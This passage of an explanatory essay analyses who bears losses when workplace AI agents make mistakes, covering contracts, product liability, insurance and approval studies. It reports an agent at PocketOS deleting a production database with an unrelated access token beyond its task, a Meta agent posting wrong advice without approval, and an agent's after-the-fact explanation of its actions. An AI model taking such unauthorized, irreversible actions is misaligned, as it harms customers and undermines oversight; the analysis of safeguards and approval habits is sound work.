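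An employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for nearly two hours employees could reach sensitive company and user data they weren't authorized to see. Meta rated the incident SEV1, its second-highest severity level. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that the company found no evidence that anyone had exploited the access or made any data public.

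Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton told The Verge that "no user data was mishandled" and that the agent had only answered a question. The Verge added that a human could have given the same bad advice. A footer identified the post as coming from a bot, and Clayton said the employee's reply in the thread showed that they knew this. In Clayton's view, the engineer who acted on the advice could have prevented the incident by knowing better or doing other checks.

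The Verge pointed out that a person might have tested the answer further before sharing it, though people give bad advice on forums too. People who answer a colleague's question also put their names to the answer, and many stay silent if they aren't sure. Coworkers lose that safeguard when an AI agent answers anything someone gives it.

The engineer who ran the agent chose some of the risk, but perhaps not much. He or she may have expected a private answer, and it isn't clear whether he or she ever planned to post one. Meta chose more of the risk by running a tool that could post without approval. The employee who followed the advice then took the step that exposed the data, and was the only person whose conduct Clayton criticized in the published statements. Futurism's *Panic Stations* describes this as shifting the blame to human error.

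Some of that blame is fair, because the warning was there and the employee could have checked. But the easiest precaution would have been to require the engineer's approval before the agent could post. The engineer, who had asked for the analysis, would then have had a chance to read it first. Relying on the footer instead left the checking to whoever came across the answer.

Stricter limits on the agent's access to data might not have helped. In ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company, said the agent hadn't needed privileged access: "It just needed a human to trust its output." The harmful change was made with the coworker's permissions, so a log of it would presumably show the coworker's name.

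### When a team shares the loss

Sharing in the results might make people careful with their colleagues' time. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) examines this incentive in a team where nobody can tell from the joint result who contributed what.

Suppose five people share a bonus pool equally. One of them can save two hours, worth $120, by not checking his AI agent's work, but this reduces the pool by $500 on average. His share of that loss is $100, so he gains $20 and the other four lose $400 between them. If all five do the same, each saves $120 worth of time but loses $500 of his bonus.

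Each team member is in the same position as the billing clerk. If the clerk were one of five equal partners who together bore the whole loss, he would bear 20% of it and check for 1.6 hours instead of 2.4. All five would be careful enough only if each one's pay changed by a full dollar for every dollar the team gained or lost, but they have only that one dollar to divide among them. Holmstrom proves that more complicated ways of dividing the whole output don't solve the problem either.

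Holmstrom's solution is for someone outside the team, such as an employer, to keep the money when the team falls short. Everyone gets the full bonus if the team meets its target and nothing if it doesn't, so one person's carelessness can cost that person the entire bonus. An outsider has to enforce this, because a team that had missed its target would rather divide whatever money was left. The rule is also harsh, because when the coordinator's AI agent deletes 1,900 households from the database, four colleagues who never touched it lose their bonuses too.

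### An AI agent in the chain

Coworkers can sometimes solve this problem by watching each other, since they often see things a manager can't. *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* (Cheng, Dogan and Yildirim, 2025) models a team whose members work in sequence. Each worker sees whether the previous one made an effort, but the manager sees only whether the project succeeds, and pays the workers only if it does.

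The manager pays the least when each worker makes an effort if the previous one did and slacks otherwise. Anyone who slacks early then causes everyone after them to slack too, and the project will probably fail. This risk makes people willing to work for less pay.

Suppose there are three workers, and effort costs each of them $105. The project always succeeds if all three make an effort, and each worker who slacks halves the chance of success. As in the basic model, an AI agent also costs $105 and always completes its work. The table shows what the manager has to pay to keep every human working.

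| Team | First position | Second position | Third position | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | $120 | $140 | $210 | $470 |
| AI agent first | $105 (AI) | $140 | $210 | $455 |
| AI agent second | $210 | $105 (AI) | $210 | $525 |
| AI agent third | $140 | $210 | $105 (AI) | $455 |

The AI agent does the most damage in the middle position, because it does its step regardless of what the first worker did. The third worker sees that step finished and carries on too. If the first worker's pay stayed at $120, they would earn $60 on average by slacking (half of $120), but only $15 by working, after the cost of effort. The manager has to raise the pay to $210 to keep the first worker from slacking.

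The totals depend heavily on the price of the AI agent. If it cost $5 instead of $105, putting it in the middle would cut the total from $470 to $425, and most managers would do it. They might not realize that the first worker would then need more pay to keep trying.

Cheng and colleagues find that the manager does best by moving the AI agent at random between the first and last positions, without telling the workers where it is. This would be hard to arrange in most offices, and it conflicts with the wish of many of the Microsoft respondents to be told when a colleague had used AI.

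Another version of the model, in which the AI agent does part of a person's job, is closer to the case of the delegating worker. If the agent does half the tasks and the person slacks on the rest, the next worker notices only half the time. The person's job now takes half the effort, but the manager has to pay the same total as before to prevent slacking. The manager would therefore rather automate a whole job or none of it. In real offices, workers often bring in the AI agent themselves, which weakens monitoring without the employer having chosen it.

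The model assumes that AI has no moral hazard, meaning that it never slacks and its work is as good as a careful person's. The first assumption is reasonable because software doesn't get bored, but the second is much less safe. The agent at Meta, for example, did its task and got the answer wrong. Once AI agents make mistakes, the next worker can't assume that a finished step was done correctly, or that a person put effort into it. A polished report used to be fair evidence that somebody had spent time on it, but some of the Microsoft respondents now search for stock phrases to work out whether anyone read it.

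Cheng and colleagues also consider an AI agent that stops when it sees that the previous worker has slacked, which restores the domino effect. With such an agent in third position, the manager in the example pays only $365. At the heating company, a scheduling agent of this kind might refuse to use a customer list until somebody has signed off on it. The researchers knew of no existing system that worked this way.

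Colleagues punish careless senders at no cost to the firm. In BetterUp's survey, 42% of workslop recipients considered the sender less trustworthy, and nearly a third were less keen to work with that person again. This gives workers who delegate to AI some reason to check its output, provided that recipients know who sent it and can safely complain. About 16% of workslop came from managers or people higher up, according to Fortune (2025). A junior employee who gets a report her boss hasn't read will probably fix it and say nothing.

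## Vendor contracts, product liability and insurance

The heating company has refunded its customers and may have to pay for the neighbor's floor. It probably won't get the money back from the coordinator, so it will turn to the vendor that supplied the AI agent, and then to its own insurer. The more the vendor and insurer pay, the less reason the company has to be careful next time, unless they attach conditions.

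### What vendors agree to pay

Most business customers accept a vendor's standard terms with a click. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the customer responsible for all activity under its account and for deciding when a person should review the output. Anthropic supplies the service "as is" and does not promise that it is accurate. Neither side owes the other for lost profits, goodwill or data, and any other damages can't exceed the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Both limits apply even if Anthropic was negligent and could have foreseen the damage.

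OpenAI's May 2025 business agreement has the same 12-month cap and also excludes indirect losses, including lost profits. It is slightly more generous, because OpenAI promises that the service will broadly match its documentation, and neither limit protects a grossly negligent party. If OpenAI breaks its security commitments, the customer can also claim indirect losses, up to the cap. The January 2026 version keeps both limits, according to ConductAtlas, an automated tracker of online terms.

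OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, also include rules specifically for AI agents. Users of its personal agents, called Dots, are responsible for the actions the agents take and the content they share. Users must also set suitable limits, review what the agents do, and monitor their own accounts for mistaken purchases. Cursor, a coding tool, can run the code it writes without asking first. Under its *Terms of Service*, anyone who turns that feature on assumes "all risks", expressly including data loss.

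Anthropic and OpenAI do accept one large risk by giving customers an indemnity (a promise to repay someone else's loss or liability) against claims that the AI's output infringes a copyright or other intellectual property right. The liability cap doesn't apply to this indemnity, though there are exceptions, such as when the customer has modified the output. It makes sense for the vendor to carry this risk because customers can't inspect the data that trained the model. Neither company offers an indemnity for an error such as deleting the wrong records, though customers can't inspect a model for that tendency either.

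Customers also indemnify vendors. A customer of Anthropic must defend Anthropic against outsiders' claims related to the customer's inputs or data. If the neighbor sued Anthropic over her floor, Anthropic could argue that her claim related to the coordinator's instruction or the customer list, and ask the heating company to pay. The heating company would have a defense to the extent that the claim arose from Anthropic's own breach of the agreement or the law. Otherwise, the heating company would bear the loss, and the cap wouldn't limit it.

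### A year's fees against a $2 million loss

Suppose an AI agent destroys a company's order records. Rebuilding them costs $500,000, and the company loses $1.5 million in profits while it does so. The table covers the case where the company can prove the vendor broke the contract, and the terms exclude lost profits but not rebuilding costs.

| Customer | Fees in the past year | Most the vendor could owe | Share of the $2 million loss |
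|---|---|---|---|
| Five users at $30 a month | $1,800 | $1,800 | 0.09% |
| 200 users at $30 a month | $72,000 | $72,000 | 3.6% |
| Software company that builds its product on the model | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | 25% |

The cap leaves the two smaller customers with almost the whole loss. The largest customer loses more from the exclusion of profits than from the cap, which is high enough to cover the rebuilding. All three could recover less than this. Anthropic also excludes liability for lost data, so it could argue that it owes nothing for the rebuilding either. And a customer who bought a service "as is" may struggle to show that the vendor broke any promise.

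Vendors have a reasonable case for capping their liability, since they don't know what each customer will connect the AI agent to. Suppose one customer in 10,000 suffers a $2 million loss each year. Full liability would cost the vendor $200 per customer per year. Passing that on equally would add 11% to the smallest customer's bill, even if that customer never connects the agent to anything important. The case for a cap is weaker when the fault is in the model, which only the vendor can fix.

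Courts sometimes refuse to enforce the liability limits in vendor contracts. California law, which governs Anthropic's terms for American customers, doesn't let a company contract out of liability for harm it causes willfully. In England, limits in standard business terms generally have to be reasonable. Large customers can negotiate a higher cap before they sign, but a small customer, such as a heating company with five subscriptions, can't. It would also need a lawyer to find out whether its limit was reasonable.

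A vendor still loses money when its product fails badly, because customers leave. That loss may matter much more than a $1,800 liability, but only if customers hear about the failure and blame the vendor.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental businesses use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday, April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers depended on, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and Railway, a cloud company, hosted the database. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published a long account the next day.

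According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a login credential that didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, which is a block of storage, using an access token it found in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token could also delete volumes. The agent sent one command, Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation, and the database was deleted in nine seconds. Railway stored the volume's backups in the volume itself, so those seemed to be lost too. The newest copy that PocketOS could restore was three months old.

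On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those companies reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment system was still billing them.

Crane also published what he called the agent's confession. When asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. Many news reports led with this reply, but it is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation of its actions whether or not the explanation is accurate. The command, which Crane and Railway both published, is much better evidence.

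Crane mostly blamed the two vendors. He pointed out that Cursor advertised "Destructive Guardrails" to stop commands that could damage live systems, and that he had paid for the most capable model and given it explicit safety rules. He blamed Railway for allowing deletion without confirmation, storing backups alongside the original data, and issuing tokens that could do anything. He wrote that Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data more than 30 hours after the deletion.

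Railway recovered the data on Sunday. According to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026), Crane said Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, got it back within 30 minutes of finding out. Cooper, who confirmed the timing to ABC News, described the cause as a "rogue customer AI" with a token that had full permissions. With that wording, he treated the AI agent as the customer's responsibility, much as Amazon did with "user error".

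Railway concedes more in its longer reply, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Abdelwahab explains that customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds, but the older route that the agent used had no such delay. Railway has since added one. It also keeps separate off-site copies of all customers' data for disasters such as fires, which is presumably how it could recover a database whose ordinary backups looked lost.

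Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about the token, but both could be largely right. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do, and that its users had been asking for one for years. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but admitted that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with too much access. Railway's narrower tokens are limited to a workspace, a project or an environment. Crane also wanted tokens limited to particular operations, such as changing web addresses, and Abdelwahab doesn't claim that Railway had those.

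| Party | What it lost | What it repaired or changed |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | A weekend of emergency work, lawyers' time, some customers' trust | Restored an old backup and rebuilt bookings by hand |
| Rental companies | Access to three months of bookings on a Saturday | Rebuilt bookings with Crane's help |
| Railway | Staff time and public criticism | Recovered the data and added a 48-hour delay |
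| Cursor | Public criticism | Nothing that it announced at the time |
| Anthropic | Some public criticism | Nothing that it announced at the time |

ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) noted that neither had made a statement about its part in the deletion. If PocketOS had agreed to Cursor's current terms and turned on automatic execution, it would have assumed the risk of this kind of loss. It may not have had a contract with Anthropic, since it used the model through Cursor.

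PocketOS could have prevented the disaster by keeping the token out of the agent's reach, or made it harmless by keeping a recent backup with another company. Crane says little about either. But Railway could protect every customer by adding a delay, and it did so within days. That looks like the cheapest precaution anyone could have taken, and no contract required it. Crane's post had over 6.8 million views by the end of the week, and a customer with the same problem but no audience might have waited longer for a chief executive's attention.

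The rental companies had the weakest position. They hadn't chosen the AI agent or the cloud host, and many probably didn't know that PocketOS used either. The recovery restored their records but didn't make up for the Saturday they lost. Whether PocketOS owes them anything depends on its contracts with them. A small software company's contracts usually also cap its liability, so each contract in the chain can pass a little more of the loss to the next customer down.

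### What Europe's new product liability rules cover

Someone harmed by a defective product may be able to claim against its manufacturer without a contract between them. In the European Union, Directive 2024/2853 updates the rules for such claims for products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Its definition of a product expressly includes software, and its recitals (the explanatory notes at the start) make clear that this covers AI systems and software that customers use over the internet.

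The manufacturer's liability is strict, but the victim must still prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the victim shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

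Article 5 gives the right to compensation only to a "natural person", meaning a human being and not a company. Article 6 then lists the damage that counts:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognized psychological harm
- damage to property, but not to the defective product itself or to property used exclusively for professional purposes
- destruction or corruption of data that are not used for professional purposes

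The test is stricter for data than for property. If an AI agent's fault ruins a laptop used for both work and games, the owner can claim for the laptop. But if it wipes a spreadsheet used for both household bills and a business, the owner can't claim for the spreadsheet, because any professional use excludes data. Family photos on the same laptop are covered, though there may be no financial loss to compensate if the owner can restore them from a backup for free.

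If PocketOS were European, it would get nothing under these rules, because it is a company and its database was professional data. The rental companies would get nothing for the same reasons. A self-employed person who lost her client files couldn't recover either, because those files are also professional data. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses on their own. Contracts and national law therefore determine who bears most of the losses that office AI agents cause.

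It could help the householder with the flooded kitchen, if she lived in the EU. She is a natural person, her kitchen is private property, and she could claim against the vendor without showing that anyone at the heating company was careless. The coordinator's carelessness wouldn't reduce what the vendor owed her, and the vendor couldn't use its contract with the heating company to limit her claim.

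She would have difficulty proving a defect. The vendor would argue that an AI agent is working properly if it deletes "inactive" customers after someone tells it to and someone approves the deletion. She would reply that people are entitled to expect such an agent to stop before it removes 1,900 paying customers. No court has yet decided a case like this under the new rules. If she won, the vendor might still try to recover the money from the heating company through the customer's indemnity.

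American law limits product claims in a similar way. Under the economic loss rule, a business generally can't use product liability to recover purely financial losses from a product that didn't work as expected. It has to rely on its contract, where the cap limits what it can recover.

### Which insurance policy might pay

Most firms that use AI agents have insurance written for other risks. General liability insurance covers a firm that injures people or damages their property, so it is the obvious policy for damage to the neighbor's floor. It is much less useful for claims over records, because the standard American policy doesn't count electronic data as tangible property and excludes damages for losing data.

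Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions insurance, covers clients' financial losses from mistakes in the services a firm sells. If the rental companies sued PocketOS over their losses that Saturday, this policy would probably cover the claim. It wouldn't pay for the weekend PocketOS spent on repairs.

Cyber insurance can cover those repairs, as well as lost income and claims over leaked personal data. But insurers designed much of this cover for attacks, and nobody attacked PocketOS. PocketOS was running the agent on a computer, and the agent used a valid token, so an insurer could argue that there was no unauthorized access. Some policies also cover "system failure", meaning an unplanned outage without an attacker, though often up to a lower limit. Cover for lost income usually begins only after a waiting period, often 8 to 12 hours, so a business that an AI agent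 stops for an afternoon might lose a good deal of income and be unable to claim for it.

A firm may therefore own three policies and find that none covers its loss. A policy may also pay because the insurer never considered AI agents and so didn't exclude them. Insurers call this "silent" cover and dislike it because they haven't priced the risk.

### Exclusions and new policies

Insurers have begun to remove silent cover for AI, meaning cover that exists only because a policy doesn't mention it. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the American insurance industry, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as libel when they arise from generative AI. A narrower version excludes only harms such as libel. Each insurer decides whether to add an exclusion,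 so two heating companies with the same AI agent may have different cover.

These exclusions could apply more widely than a buyer expects, because American courts often read the words "arising out of" broadly. The neighbor's floor flooded after an AI agent deleted a record, which led to a missed service visit, a boiler failure and then a burst pipe. An insurer could argue that the damage arose from generative AI. The company would answer that it arose from the missed visit, which is an ordinary risk of selling boiler plans. Courts will have to decide how remote the AI's role must be before the exclusion no longer applies.

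W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, drafted an even broader exclusion for professional liability policies and policies that protect company directors. It applies to claims based on any actual or alleged use of AI. Read literally, it could exclude a claim over bad advice because the adviser had used a chatbot to tidy the wording. A firm can't easily avoid such a broad exclusion by being careful, so it has a reason to stop using AI or hide its use rather than check the output.

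Other insurers sell cover for the same risk. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering AI liability cover in 2025 with underwriters at Lloyd's of London. Armilla tests a customer's AI before insuring it, and the policy can pay out if the AI later performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched the same year, combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits.

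Whether insurance covers an AI agent's mistake depends on what triggers payment. The heating company's agent might have performed as well on the day of the deletion as it had in testing, because its usual error rate was never zero. If so, a policy that pays only when performance falls wouldn't cover the deletion. A policy that covers mistakes at the normal rate would, but it would cost more because the insurer would expect some claims even when the agent performed as usual.

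### How a policy can restore care

Suppose the heating company, rather than its billing clerk, now decides how long to check the monthly statements. As before, checking costs $60 an hour and a leak costs $200,000. The premium in the table equals the insurer's expected payments, with nothing added for expenses or profit.

| Policy | Hours of checking | Monthly premium | Expected cost of the deductible | Total, including checking |
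|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cover, no conditions | 0 | $4,000 | $0 | $4,000 |
| $10,000 deductible | 0.95 | $570 | $30 | $657 |
| $50,000 deductible | 1.75 | $90 | $30 | $225 |
| Full cover if the firm checks for 2.4 hours | 2.4 | $30 | $0 | $177 |

With a larger deductible, the company pays more after an accident but less overall, because the insurer can count on it to check more. The last policy is the cheapest and leaves the company with no risk, but it works only if the insurer can confirm the checking. Delegation is worthwhile only under that policy, because under the other three, the premium and the checking cost more than the $180 a month that the AI agent saves.

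In practice, insurers would probably set conditions that are easier to verify than hours of attention. An insurer might require the firm to keep tested backups on a separate system, give each AI agent its own account with narrow permissions, and block bulk deletion unless a second person approves it. Tested, separate backups would have reduced PocketOS's lost weekend to a short interruption. A separate account with narrow permissions might have prevented the deletion, if it had also kept the agent from accessing other tokens.

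Policy conditions work only if insurers enforce them. In 2022, the insurer Travelers asked a federal court in Illinois to cancel a cyber policy held by International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers said the company had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. The company agreed to the cancellation. Cases like this give other policyholders a strong reason to do what they promised. But when an insurer refuses to pay and the firm has little money, the people it harmed may not be compensated.

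The firm, not the coordinator, also pays the deductible. This gives the company a reason to restrict her permissions or train her, and it may lead her manager to ask harder questions, but she will click "always allow" as quickly as before unless the company acts. Many small firms don't read their policy conditions until they make a claim, so the conditions may help more if a broker or insurer checks that the firm meets them before the policy starts.

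### Pricing a risk that nobody recorded

To set a premium, an insurer needs to know how often accidents happen and what they cost. Insurers have decades of claims for fires and car crashes but only a few years of scattered cases for AI agents, many of which don't mention AI. If an agent deletes 1,900 records through an employee's account and the log records only the account, the claims handler will probably file the loss under employee error. The insurer then learns nothing about the agent, and its price for covering employee error gradually rises for everyone, including firms that don't use AI agents.

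Even good records would take a long time to build up. In the billing example, a firm that checks for 0.95 hours has a 0.3% risk each month, five times the 0.06% risk of a firm that checks for 1.75 hours. An insurer that covers 100 firms of one type for a year should expect 3.6 accidents if they are the less careful type and 0.72 if they are the more careful type. But a year of claims might not reveal the difference. If the insurer sees two accidents, it learns very little, because the chance of exactly two is 18% for the less careful firms and 13% for the more careful ones.

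The insurer could learn faster from near misses, such as deletions that someone reversed in time or emails that a reviewer stopped. These are far more common than accidents, but only the firm's own logs record them. A useful log would show which agent acted, on whose instruction, with what permissions, and whether a person looked at the action before approving it. With such logs, an insurer could charge the careful firm less without waiting for either to have an accident.

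Past claims also go out of date quickly, because a vendor can replace the model behind an AI agent overnight. Last year's accident rate may then describe a product that no longer exists. The new model may make fewer mistakes, or different ones that the firm's checks weren't designed to catch.

Insurance works because most policyholders don't have accidents at the same time, but one faulty update to a shared model could make thousands of firms' AI agents fail in the same week. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in November 2025 that insurers could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not a single AI failure that caused thousands of claims at once. An insurer can limit how many customers it covers who depend on the same model, as it would limit how many houses it insures on one flood plain. But it has to know which model each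 customer's AI agents run on, and a customer whose employees connect their own tools may not know.

Firms already have a reason to avoid keeping detailed logs, because victims could use them in court. The conditions of an insurance policy can add a second reason. If a company promised its insurer that a person would review every bulk deletion, and its log shows that someone approved 1,900 of them after reading three, the insurer has a reason not to pay.

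## Do people take less care when an AI acts for them?

The marketing coordinator could have had several reasons for approving 1,900 deletions after reading three requests. She may have known that the company would pay for any mistake. She may have felt that the deletions were the AI agent's doing and not hers. Or she may have seen three correct requests and reasonably expected the rest to be correct.

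An employee may approve her AI agent's action with little checking for several reasons, and what would help depends on the reason. She may take less care because the company pays for any loss. Only this is moral hazard in the economic sense, and making her bear a larger share of the loss should lead her to check more. If she felt the result wasn't hers, it might be enough to tell her clearly that it is. If she had good grounds to trust the agent, she may have checked about the right amount and been unlucky. Tiredness can also lead her to check less, because it makes each check harder work.

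Usage data can show how little people check an AI's work, but they seldom show why. Researchers can test possible reasons in an experiment by changing one thing at a time, such as who people think did the work.

### How often people approve without looking

The best field data come from programmers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked users by default to approve commands before it ran them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Earlier that year, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since a careful person would approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work, but this may be because they read plans more closely or because plans need more correcting.

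Many users have turned off approval requests altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips approval. Among users of the command-line version, 43% have written rules that look narrow but give the agent almost complete freedom, such as letting it run any Python code. Some of them probably don't realize how much they have allowed.

To test whether people notice dangerous requests, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated check by another AI model blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic cites these results as a reason for making the automated check the default, so an independent repeat would be valuable. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and approving the command never ran anything dangerous, so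 they probably looked less closely than they would at a command that could wipe their own company's database.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. They bore none of the loss at any point, so moral hazard can't explain the decline. They may have grown tired, or come to expect harmless requests after seeing dozens of them. It's also possible that the testers who reached 50 requests were the ones who clicked fastest.

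People did better in a smaller randomized study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Participants who had to approve actions one by one let through 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw, or 40%. Those who wrote their own permission rules in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach. That comparison included 94 people, only 16 of whom wrote rules, but the result was similar after the researchers recruited more.

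In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 130 of 203 developers also said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of AI agent action without close review. Those who gave their agents more autonomy skipped close review more often, so requests may get the least attention where the agent has the most freedom. Developers who habitually inspected the changed lines of code were more careful about several risky actions, including destructive commands and access to customers' data.

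Users can't always judge an agent's request by reading it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collects 290 reports of AI agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the request lacked the information the user needed to judge it. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it also approves whatever code the script contains.

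Some users still take care when an agent acts for them. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) adjusted their supervision to the risk, the importance of the task, their trust in the agent and the time they had. But programmers may be unusually good at this, since reviewing each other's work is part of their job.

Evidence from other offices is thinner and covers all kinds of AI. The workplace software company Glean surveyed 6,000 people who work mainly on computers. According to the newsletter Confluence (2026), 69% of the AI users admitted passing on output they couldn't stand behind. That covers very different failings, from passing on work they couldn't have explained to passing on work they believed was wrong.

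### Identical documents under three labels

In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a March 2026 draft, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues tested whether people check differently when they think of an AI as an employee. They surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, 23% of whom said their organization lists AI agents on an organization or workflow chart. About a week later, 857 of the managers took part in an experiment, and the researchers analyzed results from the 813 who passed an attention check.

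Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. Human resources managers got job descriptions, and finance managers got budgets. Three groups of managers differed only in how the documents were introduced. The researchers told one group that they had used an AI tool to write the drafts. They told a second group that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them and appeared on their department's organization chart. They told the third group that the author was Alex, a human employee.

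On average, calling the AI an employee instead of a tool made no statistically significant difference to any main outcome. Review scores were almost identical under all three labels.

The label did seem to matter to managers whose organizations already list AI agents on their org charts. The table compares the two AI labels for that group.

| Outcome | "AI tool" | "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Review score (0 to 1) | 0.44 | 0.37 |
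| Share of errors caught | 37% | 30% |
| Asked for another reviewer when this could cost them | 50% | 72% |
| Accountability managers assigned to themselves | 51% | 42% |
| Accountability they assigned to the AI system | 19% | 27% |

The widely quoted 16% fall in error catching is the fall in the review score, which also drops when managers flag things that weren't errors. The share of errors caught fell by about 19%, and requests for another reviewer rose by 44%.

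These results are less certain than the headline figures suggest. If 23% of the 813 managers came from such organizations, the group contained about 190 people, or roughly 60 for each label. The researchers also couldn't randomly assign which organizations put AI on their charts. Those that do are larger on average, and the managers who responded from them were less senior. Wiles and colleagues found that none of the factors they checked, which were company size, being in the technology industry and the managers' own use of AI, explained the pattern. The evidence is strongest for the extra requests for review and weakest for the shift in accountability.

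Several accounts of the study leave out the finding that the overall differences were insignificant. The summary that Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, including Wiles, wrote for the BCG Henderson Institute omits it, as does PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn't Answer to Anyone*. Confluence also leaves out that the effect was limited to one group of managers, so its readers would think the label made managers in general careless. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* does report the overall result.

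The researchers retitled the paper in July. Human Resources Director's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* gives the same 16% for the retitled version and also reports that only the human employee's work got careful scrutiny. The March averages don't support the claim about scrutiny, because managers scored about the same on the human's drafts as on the AI tool's.

Moral hazard can't explain the label's effect, because the label didn't change the consequences of a missed error for anyone. Wiles told Human Resources Director that greater trust doesn't explain it either, since the same managers wanted other people to check more. In her view, the managers had stopped seeing the job as theirs.

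That is probably right, but not all the extra requests were attempts to pass on responsibility. Managers won reward tickets for requesting another reviewer if they had caught fewer than half the errors, and lost tickets if they had caught more. In organizations with AI on the organization chart, the "AI employee" label made managers about 17 percentage points more likely to choose whichever option left them with more tickets. Some of them may have known that their own review wasn't thorough. In a real office, though, the second review would take up a colleague's time.

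### Who gets the blame

Other experiments suggest that working with an AI can make people feel more responsible. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with about 1,800 participants in total. Participants imagined a two-member team at a bank that had made a harmful mistake with loans, such as discriminating against applicants, with no indication of which member was at fault. They gave a human team member 7 to 14 points more responsibility, on a 100-point scale, when the other member was an AI than when it was another person. This happened even when they imagined themselves as the human and could have blamed the AI.

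Nyilasy and colleagues trace the effect to a belief that an AI has less freedom to choose what it does. This could fit the org chart results if a name and job title make an AI seem more independent, but nobody has tested that. They also measured opinions about a story, and someone who accepts blame afterward may not have checked more carefully beforehand. Their result looks more like the moral crumple zone, in which the nearest human takes the blame.

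Experiments have found that people can shift blame by delegating a decision to another person. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), the economists Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher gave one player a choice between splitting money equally among four people and a split that favored the player and one other person. The player could also delegate the choice to that other person. The remaining two could then pay to punish the others. When a delegate chose the unequal split, they mostly punished the delegate, so delegating was a good way to avoid punishment.

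This is closer to moral hazard than the org chart experiment, because delegating moved a real cost to someone else. It isn't clear that delegating to an AI agent would do the same. Nobody can fine software, so a worker avoids punishment only if other people accept "the AI did it" as an excuse, and the participants in the bank experiments mostly didn't.

People also choose delegates who will do what they would rather not do themselves. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which participants tended to pick whichever delegate would give the least money away, and donations fell.

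### Asking an AI to cheat

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) found, in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, that the way people give instructions affects what they are willing to have done for them. They studied dishonesty rather than carelessness, but the finding is still relevant here.

In the first study, 597 people each saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for every point reported, so reporting ten sixes paid 60 cents. Some reported the rolls themselves. The others had to delegate the reporting to a simple computer program, and the researchers randomly assigned them one of three ways to instruct it.

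| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Typed in each result | About 95% |
| Program following rules | Wrote a rule for each number, such as "if 1, report 1" | About 75% |
| Program trained on examples | Picked an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest set of examples | About 50% |
| Program given a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

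Participants who turn a dial toward profit can leave the details to the program, while those who write "if 1, report 6" have to spell out the lie. Köbis and colleagues argue that leaving out the details makes cheating morally easier. In a second study with 801 people, participants could choose whether to delegate. About half delegated, and they behaved almost exactly like those in the first study.

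The 15% figure may overstate the effect. Any setting short of full accuracy counted as dishonest, and some people may have turned the dial toward profit because they thought the researchers expected it. The result held when the researchers reworded the two ends of the dial, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Cheating was also easier with the dial. People using it could cheat fully with one movement, while people reporting by hand had to misreport eight of the ten rolls, since the other two were already sixes.

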